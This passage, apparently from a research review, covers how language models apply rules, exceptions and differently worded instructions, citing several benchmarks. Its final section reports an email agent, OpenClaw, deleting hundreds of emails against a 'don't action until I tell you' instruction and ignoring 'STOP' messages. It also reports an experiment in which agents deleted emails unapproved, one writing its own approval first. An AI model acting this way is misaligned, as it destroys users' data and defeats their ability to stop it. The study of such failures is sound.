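The longer list of rules could explain GPT-5.5's whole drop in score from the first policy to the second. Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 scored below their estimates and Gemini scored above its estimate, so the method is rough. Many of the added rules don't apply to the conversation and may be easy to dismiss. The overall scores therefore don't establish that exceptions are harder than other rules.

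The breakdown of errors is better evidence. Exceptions make up only about a fifth of the rules in the second policy, but for most models they caused more errors than any other type of rule. A model that misjudges one exception can make two errors, by listing the exception as broken and by treating a base rule as waived when it still applies.

GPT-5.5's most common mistake with exceptions was applying one whose condition wasn't met, which accounted for 43% of the failures that Zhang and colleagues sampled. In one case, an exception covered users who asked only about the ethical balance between religious freedom and child welfare, and not about practical criteria for moderating content. The user asked about that balance but also requested detailed criteria. GPT-5.5 applied the exception because of the ethical question and overlooked the request for criteria.

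This is the opposite of Opus's error in the spacecraft test, where it failed to apply exceptions that did hold. General advice to take exceptions seriously, or to interpret them narrowly, may therefore correct one error while encouraging the other. It is safer to spell out the condition and test the model on cases that barely meet it and cases that barely miss it.

The fictional framework caused a more specific problem with conditional rules. When a conditional rule makes Rule 16 stricter and the chatbot fails to meet the stricter requirement, the answer should list only Rule 16. GPT-5.5 wrongly listed conditional rules in 2% of cases with the second policy and 26% with the third. The invented terms seem to have obscured the fact that these rules only modify others.

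The labels in this benchmark come from majority votes among other models. Human experts agreed with the labels over 90% of the time in the samples they reviewed, but nobody measured how well people would do on the task itself. Like errors in judging long checklists, even rare labelling errors would lower the highest possible score.

### Judging one rule at a time

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 judge one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered, and then combined the verdicts. Exact matches rose from 35.3% to 51.5% on policies with exceptions, fell from 54.0% to 47.8% on those with independent rules, and hardly changed with the fictional framework. For GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open model designed to apply custom policies, exact matches on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%.

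Since the method helped GPT-5.5 only when exceptions and conditions were involved, much of the benefit probably came from gathering the related rules. A model reading the full policy has to notice that Rule 20 changes Rule 3, although 16 other rules separate them. But the experiment changed two things at once, and it didn't test whether moving the exception next to its rule would alone have helped as much. Judging each rule separately also takes about 29 requests per conversation instead of one.

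Raising GPT-5.5 from low to its highest reasoning effort also helped, though it made little difference with independent rules. On a more lenient score that credits near matches, the higher effort added 5.5 points with exceptions and 14.5 with the fictional framework.

### Finding the exception among other rules

*RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scatters the relevant rules among many irrelevant ones. The benchmark started with 200 simple if-then rules taken from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and book summaries. A model then made each rule more complicated in five rounds, the last of which could add an exception, a conflicting rule or a requirement that nothing may override. For example, a rule that a contract can't be transferred without consent might gain the words "except where the assignment is to an affiliate".

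Yu and colleagues tested eleven models on 96 scenarios, with reasoning switched off where possible. Each scenario requires five rules, which the model has to find in a pool of 200. A judge model scored each answer out of 100, including the steps that led to the conclusion. GPT-5.5 scored highest when all five rules came from the same kind of source (53.8), and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest when the sources were mixed (50.3).

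Models correctly applied 34.6% of the rules with exceptions, the lowest share of the six types. Even the highest share, for rules with conflicts, was only 42.7%. These figures count a rule as a failure if the model never found it, so they partly measure how well models find rules.

Questions that asked directly about a special case had the highest average score (43.5), and questions about which of several competing rules took priority had the lowest (28.4). Models may handle an exception better when the question draws attention to it, but this explanation is tentative because each kind of question had only 14 or 15 scenarios.

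Models had the most difficulty with long chains of reasoning. The average score was 68.1 when the longest chain had two steps, 40.0 with three and 31.2 with four. Shortening the list of rules helped only partly. MiniMax-M2.7 scored 25.4 with 200 rules and 40.5 when it received just the five it needed.

Reasoning was mostly off, so these scores probably understate what the same models can do with it on. The scenarios are also unusually difficult, since each combines five rules that average about 70 words. A shop whose refund rule has one exception therefore shouldn't expect its model to fail two-thirds of the time.

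### When exceptions refer to each other

Two rules can each be an exception to the other. Suppose a loyalty discount applies unless a holiday discount does, and the holiday discount applies unless the loyalty discount does. Either discount can consistently apply without the other, and the rules don't determine which. Logicians have several formal ways to interpret the negation in such a loop.

| Reading | How it treats the loop | Does the loyalty discount apply? |
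|---|---|---|
| Closed-world search | looks for a proof and never finishes | cannot be determined |
| Well-founded | leaves both discounts undefined | cannot be determined |
| Credulous | accepts anything true in at least one consistent outcome | yes |
| Skeptical | accepts only what is true in every consistent outcome | no |

*Not What You Meant* tested whether models can follow one of these readings when the prompt names it. The researchers generated 120 sets of rules, used logic software to find the correct answer under each reading, and turned the rules into plain sentences. A quarter of the sets had the same answer under every reading. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

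| Model | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | Closed-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 98 | 81 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 72 | 61 | 74 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72 | 64 | 31 | 43 |
| Llama3-8B | 62 | 67 | 36 | 31 |

When o4-mini went wrong, it usually recognised that the loop was undefined but then treated "undefined" as "false" in the next step.

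Correct answers from the smaller models often came from faulty reasoning. A loop of three rules may have no consistent outcome. By convention, the skeptical answer is then "yes", because no outcome exists in which the statement is false. Llama3-8B answered 25 of 30 such questions correctly, but the lack of a consistent outcome never appeared in its reasoning. On the same 30 sets under the credulous reading, where the answer is "no", it got 2 right. It had mostly followed the rules forward to "yes" without accounting for the loop.

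Reordering the rules did not change the correct answers, but it did change the smaller models' answers. Each question appeared with its rules in four orders. The three open models gave inconsistent answers to between 54% and 67% of the questions, o4-mini to 15%, Sonnet 5 to 1% and GPT-5.6 Sol to none. With a weaker model, moving an exception within the prompt therefore needs testing.

Results from Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show that the best models can now handle the logic of nested exceptions, at least when they are given the intended reading and the facts. The puzzles all used rule sets of the same size, so larger sets might still cause errors. Real policies also require deciding whether a condition holds, which the puzzles did not test.

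### Three remedies for weaker models

*Not What You Meant* also tested three remedies on 44 sets of rules under the well-founded reading. In one, the model only translated the rules into a formal program, and logic software worked out the answer. In another, the model was instructed to state the reading and then give the truth value of every statement before answering. Unusable answers count as wrong in the table.

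| Model | Direct answer | Values first | Translation and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 59% | 82% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 45% | 57% | 77% |
| Llama3-8B | 48% | 48% | 70% |

Translation helped every model, and many of the remaining errors came from programs the models wrote badly. Prompting for values first helped two of the three models. The paper also reports a gain for Llama, from 49% to 62%, but only by excluding unreadable answers. The prompt also explained how to handle undefined statements, and that explanation may have helped as much as the extra checking.

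The third remedy was to train small models on worked solutions that the software had checked. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on new sets of rules rose from 41% to 91%. On sentences in an unfamiliar style, however, it got 28 of 44 right, compared with 30 before training. It had learned to handle the problem in one kind of wording, so rewriting the policy could remove the benefit.

### Sentence, separate rule or table

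None of these four studies gave models the same exception in several forms, so they offer only indirect evidence about which form works best. The shop could write its exception in the same sentence as the rule:

*Refunds of $200 or less need no approval, except on gift cards.*

The results for judging one rule at a time suggest that keeping an exception next to what it modifies is useful. This works well for a single exception, but when there is a second, the reader again has to guess what it modifies.

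The shop could instead write separate rules and state their priority:

1. *Refunds above $200 need approval.*
2. *Refunds of $200 or less need no approval.*
3. *Every refund on a gift card needs approval. This overrides rule 2.*

Separate rules are easier to add and to check, but each must name the rule it overrides. Yu and colleagues unintentionally illustrate the risk with an example policy that allows refunds within seven days, forbids them for opened items, and adds that defective items "can still be refunded". The last rule clearly overrides the ban on opened items, but it's unclear whether it also overrides the time limit and allows a defective item to be returned on day ten.

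Naming the overridden rule makes an exception's meaning clear but doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it correctly. The exceptions in *SafePyramid* all name the rule they change, and models still misapplied them. A short name such as "the small-refund rule" is safer than a rule number, which changes when someone inserts a new rule earlier in the list.

The third form is a table of cases:

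| Amount | On a gift card? | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|
| $200 or less | no | no |
| $200 or less | yes | yes |
| above $200 | no | yes |
| above $200 | yes | yes |

A table contains no "unless", so no exception can attach to the wrong part of a sentence. The writer also has to decide every case, and each row can serve as a test. However, tables can get large, because n yes-or-no conditions have 2ⁿ combinations. Five conditions make 32 rows, although the writer can often merge some. The earlier results on conditional branches suggest that a weaker model may also favor the first rows of a long table.

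A short chain often needs none of these forms, because the formulas from the truth table turn back into plain sentences. If C cancels the exception, the shop can write, "Get approval if the refund is above $200 or is on a gift card." If C is a second exception, it can write, "Get approval if the refund is above $200 and is not on a gift card." The same method works for the spacecraft statute:

*Applicants need 500 flight hours and a licence if they have fewer than 1,000 hours and are either under 60 or flying an orbital mission.*

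This version is equivalent to the original chain and makes clear that age doesn't matter for someone with 1,000 hours. It is harder to maintain because it no longer follows the structure of the statute, and anyone adding an exception has to work out the whole condition again. The writer can keep the original chain as the official policy and give the model the simplified sentence, as long as someone compares the two on every combination of conditions after each change.

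## Choosing and testing the wording

A writer can state almost any rule in several equivalent ways, but the wording that is clearest to people may not be the one a model follows best. Experiments on word counts show that compliance can differ greatly between equivalent wordings, while experiments on ordinary questions find much smaller effects. The results differ partly because of what the experiments average over and partly because of how they score the answers.

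### Twelve ways to ask for N words

Zhan and colleagues made the most controlled comparison, using a test suite called WISE. It has 100 short factual or explanatory requests, such as naming the largest planet, each with a target of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Every model answered every request three times under each wording, and one program counted all the words in the visible answer. Only the sentence stating the limit changed, so any difference in compliance between wordings comes from that sentence or from chance.

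The main results leave out two of the thirteen models. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about three words on average whether the target was 8, 10 or 12, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite behaved similarly. The researchers hadn't kept the raw responses, so they couldn't rule out that their own software had lost part of the text. The other eleven models produced 3,300 answers per wording in each of two runs.

| Wording | First run | Second run |
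|---|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% | – |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% | 49.2% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% | – |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% | – |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% | – |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words. | – | 36.9% |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words. | – | 34.0% |
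| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% | 27.9% |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N. | – | 25.2% |
| Use no word count except N. | – | 18.7% |

The two wordings that appear in both runs moved by a point or less, so chance can't explain gaps of 10 to 30 points.

The errors also got larger. When models broke the limit, they missed by about 1.4 words on average with the plain wording, "Answer using exactly N words", and by about 4 with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". With "Use no word count except N", models sometimes did not write a full sentence, and 9.3% of answers had at most two words, compared with 0.5% for the plain wording. Asked to name the largest planet in five words, DeepSeek Chat wrote "Jupiter is the largest planet" with the plain wording and "Jupiter" with "Use no word count except N".

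Negation doesn't explain the results in the table. "Do not fail to" is a double negative and didn't lower performance, and "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" lowered it so little that the difference could be chance. Zhan and colleagues then tried two more affirmative sentences on nine of the models. One was longer ("Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words") and the other put the number last ("The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N").

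| Model | Answer using exactly N words | Longer sentence | Number last | Avoid … other than N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 54.9% | 48.2% | 36.7% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 64.3% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.3% | 55.0% | 56.7% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.3% | 63.0% | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.3% | 34.7% | 21.7% | 5.0% |

A sentence with no negative word in it lost 18 points, nearly as much as the one with "avoid".

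On average, the four wordings that contain the unbroken phrase "exactly N words" lost at most 7 points compared with the plain wording, and the eight without it lost between 9 and 31. This may be because people usually ask for a length in those words, so models have probably seen the phrase far more often in training than "no word count except N". That explanation is a guess made after seeing the results, and the experiment didn't test it. Still, it would be sensible to state a limit in the words people usually use, with the number next to its unit.

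The averages also hide large differences between models, and no ranking of wordings holds for every model. Claude Opus 4.8's compliance did not drop with "Avoid using any number of words other than N", but it fell 45 points when the number came last and was only 24.0% with "Use no word count except N". Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never complied with the "avoid" wording, and putting the number last barely affected GPT-5.5.

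### Keywords, ranges and JSON

Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison on six models with three other constraints, wording each constraint as a positive instruction, a direct prohibition and an "avoid" instruction.

| Constraint | Positive | Prohibition | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a keyword exactly once | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| Write 8 to 12 words | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| Return JSON with exactly the requested keys | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

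On the keyword constraint, models mostly failed by leaving the word out. Across the six models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of answers without the keyword rose from 22.8% under the positive wording to 58.9% under "avoid", as though many models had read the instruction as a ban on the word. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 70.3% to 9.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5, whose score had collapsed when "avoid" introduced a word count, scored 78.7% under the positive wording and 77.7% under "avoid". A model that handles a kind of sentence badly on one constraint may therefore handle it well on another, so each constraint needs its own test.

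The range lost little, probably because a wide target leaves more answers acceptable even when the wording is awkward.

For JSON, "avoid" did best, but nearly all of its advantage came from GPT-4o mini, which rose from 7.0% to 55.0%. The other five models averaged 14.3% with the positive wording and 13.7% with "avoid". Both Claude models scored zero with every wording. Almost all the failures were answers that the program couldn't parse. In the paper's examples, this was because models put code-block markers around an otherwise valid object. In one example, GPT-4o mini added these markers under the positive wording and omitted them under "avoid". The result shows that "avoid" isn't always harmful, but it is weak evidence for which wording to use for JSON.

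### Changes in ranking

Wording can also change which model looks best. When "Use no word count except N" replaced the plain wording, 24.1% of the pairs among the eleven models swapped order. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from first to fifth, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first.

Some pairs would have swapped even without a change in wording, because several models had almost the same score. Between the two runs of the plain wording, 5 of the 55 pairs (9%) reversed, going by the scores that Zhan and colleagues list for each model. "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words" reversed 7.4%, so it had no visible effect on the ranking beyond chance. The 24.1% is well above both. Anyone choosing a model from a single-template benchmark should treat close scores as ties.

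### Human readers and the limits of WISE

The five people who checked the meaning saw only six of the twelve wordings, each at all four target lengths. For each of the six, including the three that models followed least, at least 18 of the 20 judgments were that it meant "exactly N words". The check left out the sentence with the number last, "Do not fail to", and the plain prohibitions. Those are hard to misread, but only the researchers judged them equivalent. A few people may also take "avoid" to mean "try not to", which would make the rule softer than the original, but 18 of 20 judgments went against that reading, so it can't explain a loss of 20 points.

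The numbers don't carry over to ordinary work. The answers were only 5 to 12 words long, which leaves no room to correct a bad start, and an exact count is the hardest kind of length instruction to follow. About half of the eleven models were small or low-cost versions. GPT-5.5 ran without reasoning, so it couldn't draft an answer and count the words before replying. Wording should matter less when a model can do this, though WISE didn't test that. WISE does show that equivalent wordings can get very different compliance from current models, including one as strong as Claude Opus 4.8.

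### Ten related prompts

Dong and colleagues measured consistency on a wider range of constraints and 46 models. Their benchmark, IFEval++, adds nine variants of each of the 541 prompts in IFEval. Three variants rephrase the prompt. Three add a distractor, which is a compatible extra requirement that isn't scored. The last three change the constraint or the task, for example by asking for a different number of words. A model wrote the variants, and GPT-5-mini, which was given the checking code, screened them for errors. In a trial, it caught 898 of 900 deliberately flawed prompts.

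The measure, reliable@k, gives credit only for complete consistency:

reliable@k = 1 if the responses to all k related prompts pass, and 0 otherwise

The benchmark averages this over all items. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts but passed all ten versions for only 78.4% of items, a relative drop of 18.3%. It was the most reliable model in the study. The smallest Qwen3 model's score dropped by 61.8%.

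Some drop follows from the definition. If GPT-5 passed every prompt with a probability of 95.9% and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten only 0.959¹⁰, or about 66%, of the time, even if wording made no difference. It fully passed 78.4% of items because its failures clustered on the same ones. A user who tried all ten versions of a request would meet at least one failure on the other 21.6%. Neither the 21.6% nor the 18.3% measures the loss from rewording.

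The scores for each kind of relative, shown in the three middle columns, come closer to that. Each column counts an item only if the model passed the original prompt and all three relatives of that kind.

| Model | Original only | Rephrased | Distractor added | Constraint or task changed | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
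| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

Only the rephrased prompts are equivalent wordings, and they reduced performance the least. A distractor gives the model one more thing to do, and a changed constraint may be harder to follow.

Even the small drop seen with rephrased prompts may not come from the new wording. Dong and colleagues also ran the original prompts ten times each with random sampling. Llama 3.3 70B passed all ten runs on 85.6% of the prompts and all four rephrased versions on 88.9%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.0% and 79.5%. The comparison is rough, because ten attempts offer more chances to fail than four and the rephrased prompts ran without random sampling. But it provides no evidence that ordinary rephrasing hurts these two models more than repeating the same prompt.

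This is more consistent with WISE than it first appears. The model that wrote the rephrasings in WISE produced natural requests, such as a post that "should be at least 400 words long", rather than constructions like "use no word count except 400". Ordinary variation between careful writers seems fairly safe, while unusual constructions cause problems.

Some constraints were much less stable than others. On average, six strong models had 99.1% accuracy when asked to give an answer a title, and passed all ten versions of 96.0% of those items. The figures were 94.3% and 69.8% for forbidden words, and 79.7% and 38.7% for writing entirely in capitals. These averages mix rephrasings with changed tasks, so they show where to test most carefully, but not whether wording caused the failures. In the pilot on neighbouring word limits that led to this benchmark, the same kind of instability appeared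 when only the number changed.

Raising the reasoning effort usually made models more consistent, especially GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less consistent. Dong and colleagues also found that sampling several answers and keeping one that passes a check works better than predicting failures or retraining the model, but this requires a checker outside the prompt.

### When rewording changes little

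In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that rewording had no reliable effect in a test of moral and practical choices. They asked models what to handle first in scenes where a person or animal is safe but an object is about to be damaged. In one scene, a dog stands in five centimetres of water next to an e-reader that has just fallen in. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of 285 scenes once, and the researchers kept the 262 rewrites that two other models accepted as equivalent.

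| Model | Chose the person or animal, original | Rewritten | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −6.3 to +0.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | −4.8 to +9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −5.6 to +3.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −22.3 to +9.8 |

All four intervals include zero, as do the four for a second measure of the same choices. This makes a large average effect unlikely for Kimi K3 but shows very little about Jev, whose interval includes a drop of 22 points. Li and colleagues say the result doesn't show that arbitrary rewording has no effect.

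The design also differs from WISE in a way that favours a null result. Every scene got its own rewrite, so if some rewrites pushed a model toward the dog and others toward the e-reader, their effects would cancel in the average. WISE applied each sentence to all 100 requests, so any harm a sentence did added up. Harm from a bad wording would add up in the same way for someone who writes one system prompt and uses it thousands of times.

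Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, did find an average effect. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 34 models. Accuracy declined significantly, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. The stable ranking is less surprising than it would be in WISE, because the models' average accuracy ranged from 24%, about what guessing achieves, to 87%. Most of the models were small, and all are now old. The paraphrasing prompt also told GPT-4o mini to avoid negations, so the study provides no evidence about their effect.

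### When the scoring exaggerates the effect

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the way researchers mark the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each in twelve templates. One benchmark, ARC-Challenge, consists of multiple-choice science questions. The traditional way to score it is to compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options, without letting the model write an answer. Under that method, the accuracy of Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judge read written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge. Twelve values with such a small standard deviation can't lie more than about 2.5 points apart, so this is probably a slip for 1.7.)

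The same thing can happen with written answers. If a program scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference answer, a prompt template that leads the model to use synonyms will lower the score even though the content is just as good. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the sensitivity to prompt wording in earlier studies is an artifact of scoring.

Their own results limit the argument. On a set of mathematics problems, where the checking program could recognise equivalent expressions, its results were about as stable as the judge's. The problem therefore arises when a rigid program checks answers that can be correctly written in more than one way. An exact word count allows no such variation, so a seven-word answer fails an eight-word requirement whether a program or a judge checks it. The objection does weaken the JSON result in WISE, where a more tolerant program would have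 accepted many of the rejected answers. Whether that tolerance is right depends on the software that receives the JSON.

Stable averages can also hide changes in individual answers. When people graded the answers to 300 of the questions, the verdict was the same under all twelve templates for 73% of them, but for only 52% of the hardest science questions. For the rest, the choice of template changed whether the graders marked the model right. This hardly matters when comparing models on a benchmark, but it matters more to a shop with a single refund rule.

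### "Must", "should" and other ways to press harder

Writers often try to improve compliance with stronger words. In WISE, "Never use more or fewer than N words" got 40.8% and "Do not use more or fewer than N words" got 39.0%, a difference too small to matter. Dong and colleagues tried a system prompt that encouraged models to follow instructions better, and it didn't help. In the experiment on topic bans, telling company chatbots to refuse forbidden topics "immediately" didn't help either.

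"Must" and "should" differ in meaning as well as in force. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) compared "must" and "have to" with weaker expressions such as "recommend" and "consider". It found that models overwhelmingly classify sentences with "must" or "have to" as obligations, even in a set of everyday statements that oblige no one. The study tested how models label sentences, and a model can recognise an obligation and still fail to meet it. Still, the finding is a good reason to use "must" for hard limits and keep "should" for preferences, since a reader may fairly take "should" as advice that allows exceptions.

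The distinction may be lost if a model rewrites the rule. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) reports that AI-generated text uses fewer positive words of obligation, such as "must", than contemporary human writing in every comparison it made. The study looked at writing in general, not restated rules, but anyone who asks a model to polish a policy should still check that it has kept each "must".

### Prose, lists and pseudocode

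The evidence on format is mostly indirect. Hua and colleagues note that changing answer labels from letters to numbers reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, but traditional scoring exaggerates this kind of effect. In the experiment that redefined the symbols of a programming language, when the rules conflicted with the models' usual behavior, switching to a second formal notation made one model perform much worse and another perform better.

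Dong and colleagues cite work in which models often did better when lists of constraints ran from hardest to easiest. This order is easy to try, but the study of 21 writing constraints found that models differ in whether they follow early or late constraints more reliably.

Pseudocode shares an advantage with a table of cases, since no exception can attach to the wrong clause. The shop's refund rule would become:

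approval_required = amount > 200 or on_gift_card

This line leaves "on_gift_card" undefined, as the prose did, and it relies on the model to connect the variable names to the facts of a case. The shop can test it alongside the sentences as one more equivalent wording.

### A test procedure

Suppose refund notices have to mention the order number exactly once. The shop might compare these wordings:

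- *Mention the order number exactly once.*
- *Do not mention the order number more or less than once.*
- *The notice must contain the order number one time only.*

A model can help write such variants, but asking it to choose among them is unlikely to work. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models can produce variations of a prompt but can't assess which are most effective. Dong and colleagues had two small models rate their confidence that they would follow various prompts. When one prompt that the model later followed was compared with one that it didn't, Qwen3-8B had been more confident about the one it followed 55% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 52%, where guessing gives 50%. The model's familiarity with a prompt's text was no better at predicting success.

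Next, a few people who didn't write the variants should check that the variants are equivalent. It is better to give them cases than to ask whether the sentences mean the same thing. Here they would see notices in which the order number is missing, appears once or appears twice, and decide which notices each sentence allows. The cases should include awkward ones, such as a notice with the number in both the subject line and the text. If people disagree about a case, the wording is ambiguous, and the shop should fix it before blaming the model.

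The runs should differ only in the sentence under test, with the same model version, system prompt, reasoning setting, temperature, checker and set of orders for every wording. A hundred different orders are more informative than ten orders run ten times each, because repeated answers to one prompt tend to pass or fail together. Alternating the wordings is also better than testing one on Monday and another on Friday, since the spacecraft experiment suggests that a model can change without notice.

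Zhan and colleagues suggest reporting three figures. If C is the compliance rate of each wording, they are:

mean = average of C over all wordings

worst = lowest C

gap = highest C − lowest C

| WISE test | Plain positive wording | Mean | Worst | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count, first run | 49.5% | 42.5% | 28.9% | 21.2 |
| Exact count, second run | 49.2% | 32.0% | 18.7% | 30.5 |
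| Keyword exactly once | 77.4% | 59.0% | 44.3% | 33.2 |
| 8 to 12 words | 89.4% | 85.3% | 80.6% | 8.8 |
| JSON | 13.1% | 16.6% | 13.1% | 7.6 |

All three figures depend on which wordings the tester included, so they are only meaningful alongside a list of those wordings. The mean for exact counts fell by 10 points between the two runs because the second run had more awkward sentences, while the plain wording scored the same in both.

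If the shop controls the system prompt and nobody rewrites it, the best wording matters most, and the shop should keep it word for word. If branch managers or other models will restate the rule, the worst figure is a better guide to what will happen.

### How large a gap could be chance

With 100 independent runs of each wording and compliance near 50%, the margin of error for the difference between two wordings is:

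1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.139

Two equally good wordings will therefore differ by no more than about 14 points in 95% of such tests. If the first sentence passes 56 times and the second 45 times, the shop has no good evidence that the first is better. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 770 runs of each wording. Results vary less when compliance is near 95%, so 100 runs of each wording give a margin of about 6 points.

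The 14-point figure applies to two wordings chosen in advance. The gap between the best and worst of several is larger, because the tester picks the extremes after seeing the results. With six equally good wordings and 100 runs each, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 13 points, and the gap would exceed 20 points in one test in twenty. The simplest protection is to rerun the best and worst wordings on new orders and rely only on the second result.

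The same arithmetic applies to WISE. Each model gave 300 answers per wording, so the margin for a single model is at least 8 points, and probably more because each request appears three times. GPT-5.5 scored 62.7% with "Answer using exactly N words" and 67.0% with "Do not use more or fewer than N words". That 4.3-point difference is within the margin, so it isn't evidence that the prohibition works better for this model. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 54.7% to 4.7% with "avoid", which is far outside any such margin.

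The test result applies only to the model tested, so a new model needs a new test. It also applies only to prompts that contain the whole rule, and a different wording may better preserve the rule when it is summarized.

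## Keeping a constraint through summaries and handoffs

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent running on her Mac mini, to look through her email. Her instruction, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, was to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent began deleting emails. She sent messages from her phone, including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept going until she ran to the computer. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

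Yue said that the large inbox had triggered compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter version (usually a summary), and that her instruction got lost in the process. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her* quotes her calling it a "rookie mistake". She may well be right about compaction, but it doesn't explain everything. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and wasn't sure whether she had missed one. Compaction also can't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, since she sent those messages after the compaction.

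### An inbox experiment

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with the open model gpt-oss-120b. They gave it 460 emails and a deletion tool that worked without confirmation, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the software replaced it with a summary. A scripted user then sent messages such as "Keep going" and never approved a deletion.

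The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the constraint (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary lost it (37%).

The hundred sessions aren't independent, because they continue 20 runs with five phrases each. The experiment also had no sessions that continued past 100,000 tokens without compaction, so part of the change could come from the sessions getting longer. The contrast between 8% and 37% is better evidence that losing the constraint mattered, although only five summaries kept it.

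When the scripted user restated the constraint in the first message after compaction, 13 of 100 sessions still had an unapproved deletion. In one, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. The summaries may partly explain these failures, because they were the same with and without the reminder. At least one had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails, so the reminder contradicted the task in the summary. Sessions could also run for tens of thousands of tokens after the reminder.

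### Retention, compliance and effective retention

Wang and colleagues call an instruction like Yue's a side constraint because it governs how the model carries out a task and keeps applying in later turns. To measure how often such constraints survive, they built ConPact, a test suite with 15 constraints, such as never sending emails on the user's behalf or always using metric units. They inserted each constraint into 150 histories (50 each of chat, tool use and research), usually in the first message. The histories were about 100,000 tokens long, and compaction shrank them to an average of 1/182 of their length.

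Retention is the share of constraints that remain in the compacted text as instructions. GPT-5.4 judged retention, and its judgments matched a human's on all 50 examples that both checked. Compliance is how often a model, given the compacted text and a new request, picks the response that obeys the constraint over one that breaks it.

A model will often pick the right response by luck or habit, so Wang and colleagues also calculate effective retention:

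effective retention = (C_summary − C_none) / (C_best − C_none)

The share of a constraint's effect on compliance that survives compaction is (C_summary − C_none) / (C_best − C_none). C_summary is compliance after compaction, C_none is compliance with a full history that never contained the constraint, and C_best is compliance when the constraint comes right after the compacted text. For one way of compacting the tool-use histories, these were 60.7%, 46.1% and 98.4%, so about 28% of the effect survived (14.6 / 52.3).

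Most of the missing 72% would be missing even without compaction, because the model has trouble following a rule stated 100,000 tokens earlier. With the full history, including the constraint, compliance was only 65.1%, which would score 36% on the same scale. For a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, compaction raised compliance from 45.7% with the full history to 59.8% with a summary.

### How many constraints survived

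The table shows retention for some of the methods. The "general" prompt is a request for anything useful for continuing the task. The other prompt, which OpenClaw uses, has a section for constraints and preferences.

| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, constraints section | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
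| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, constraints section | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

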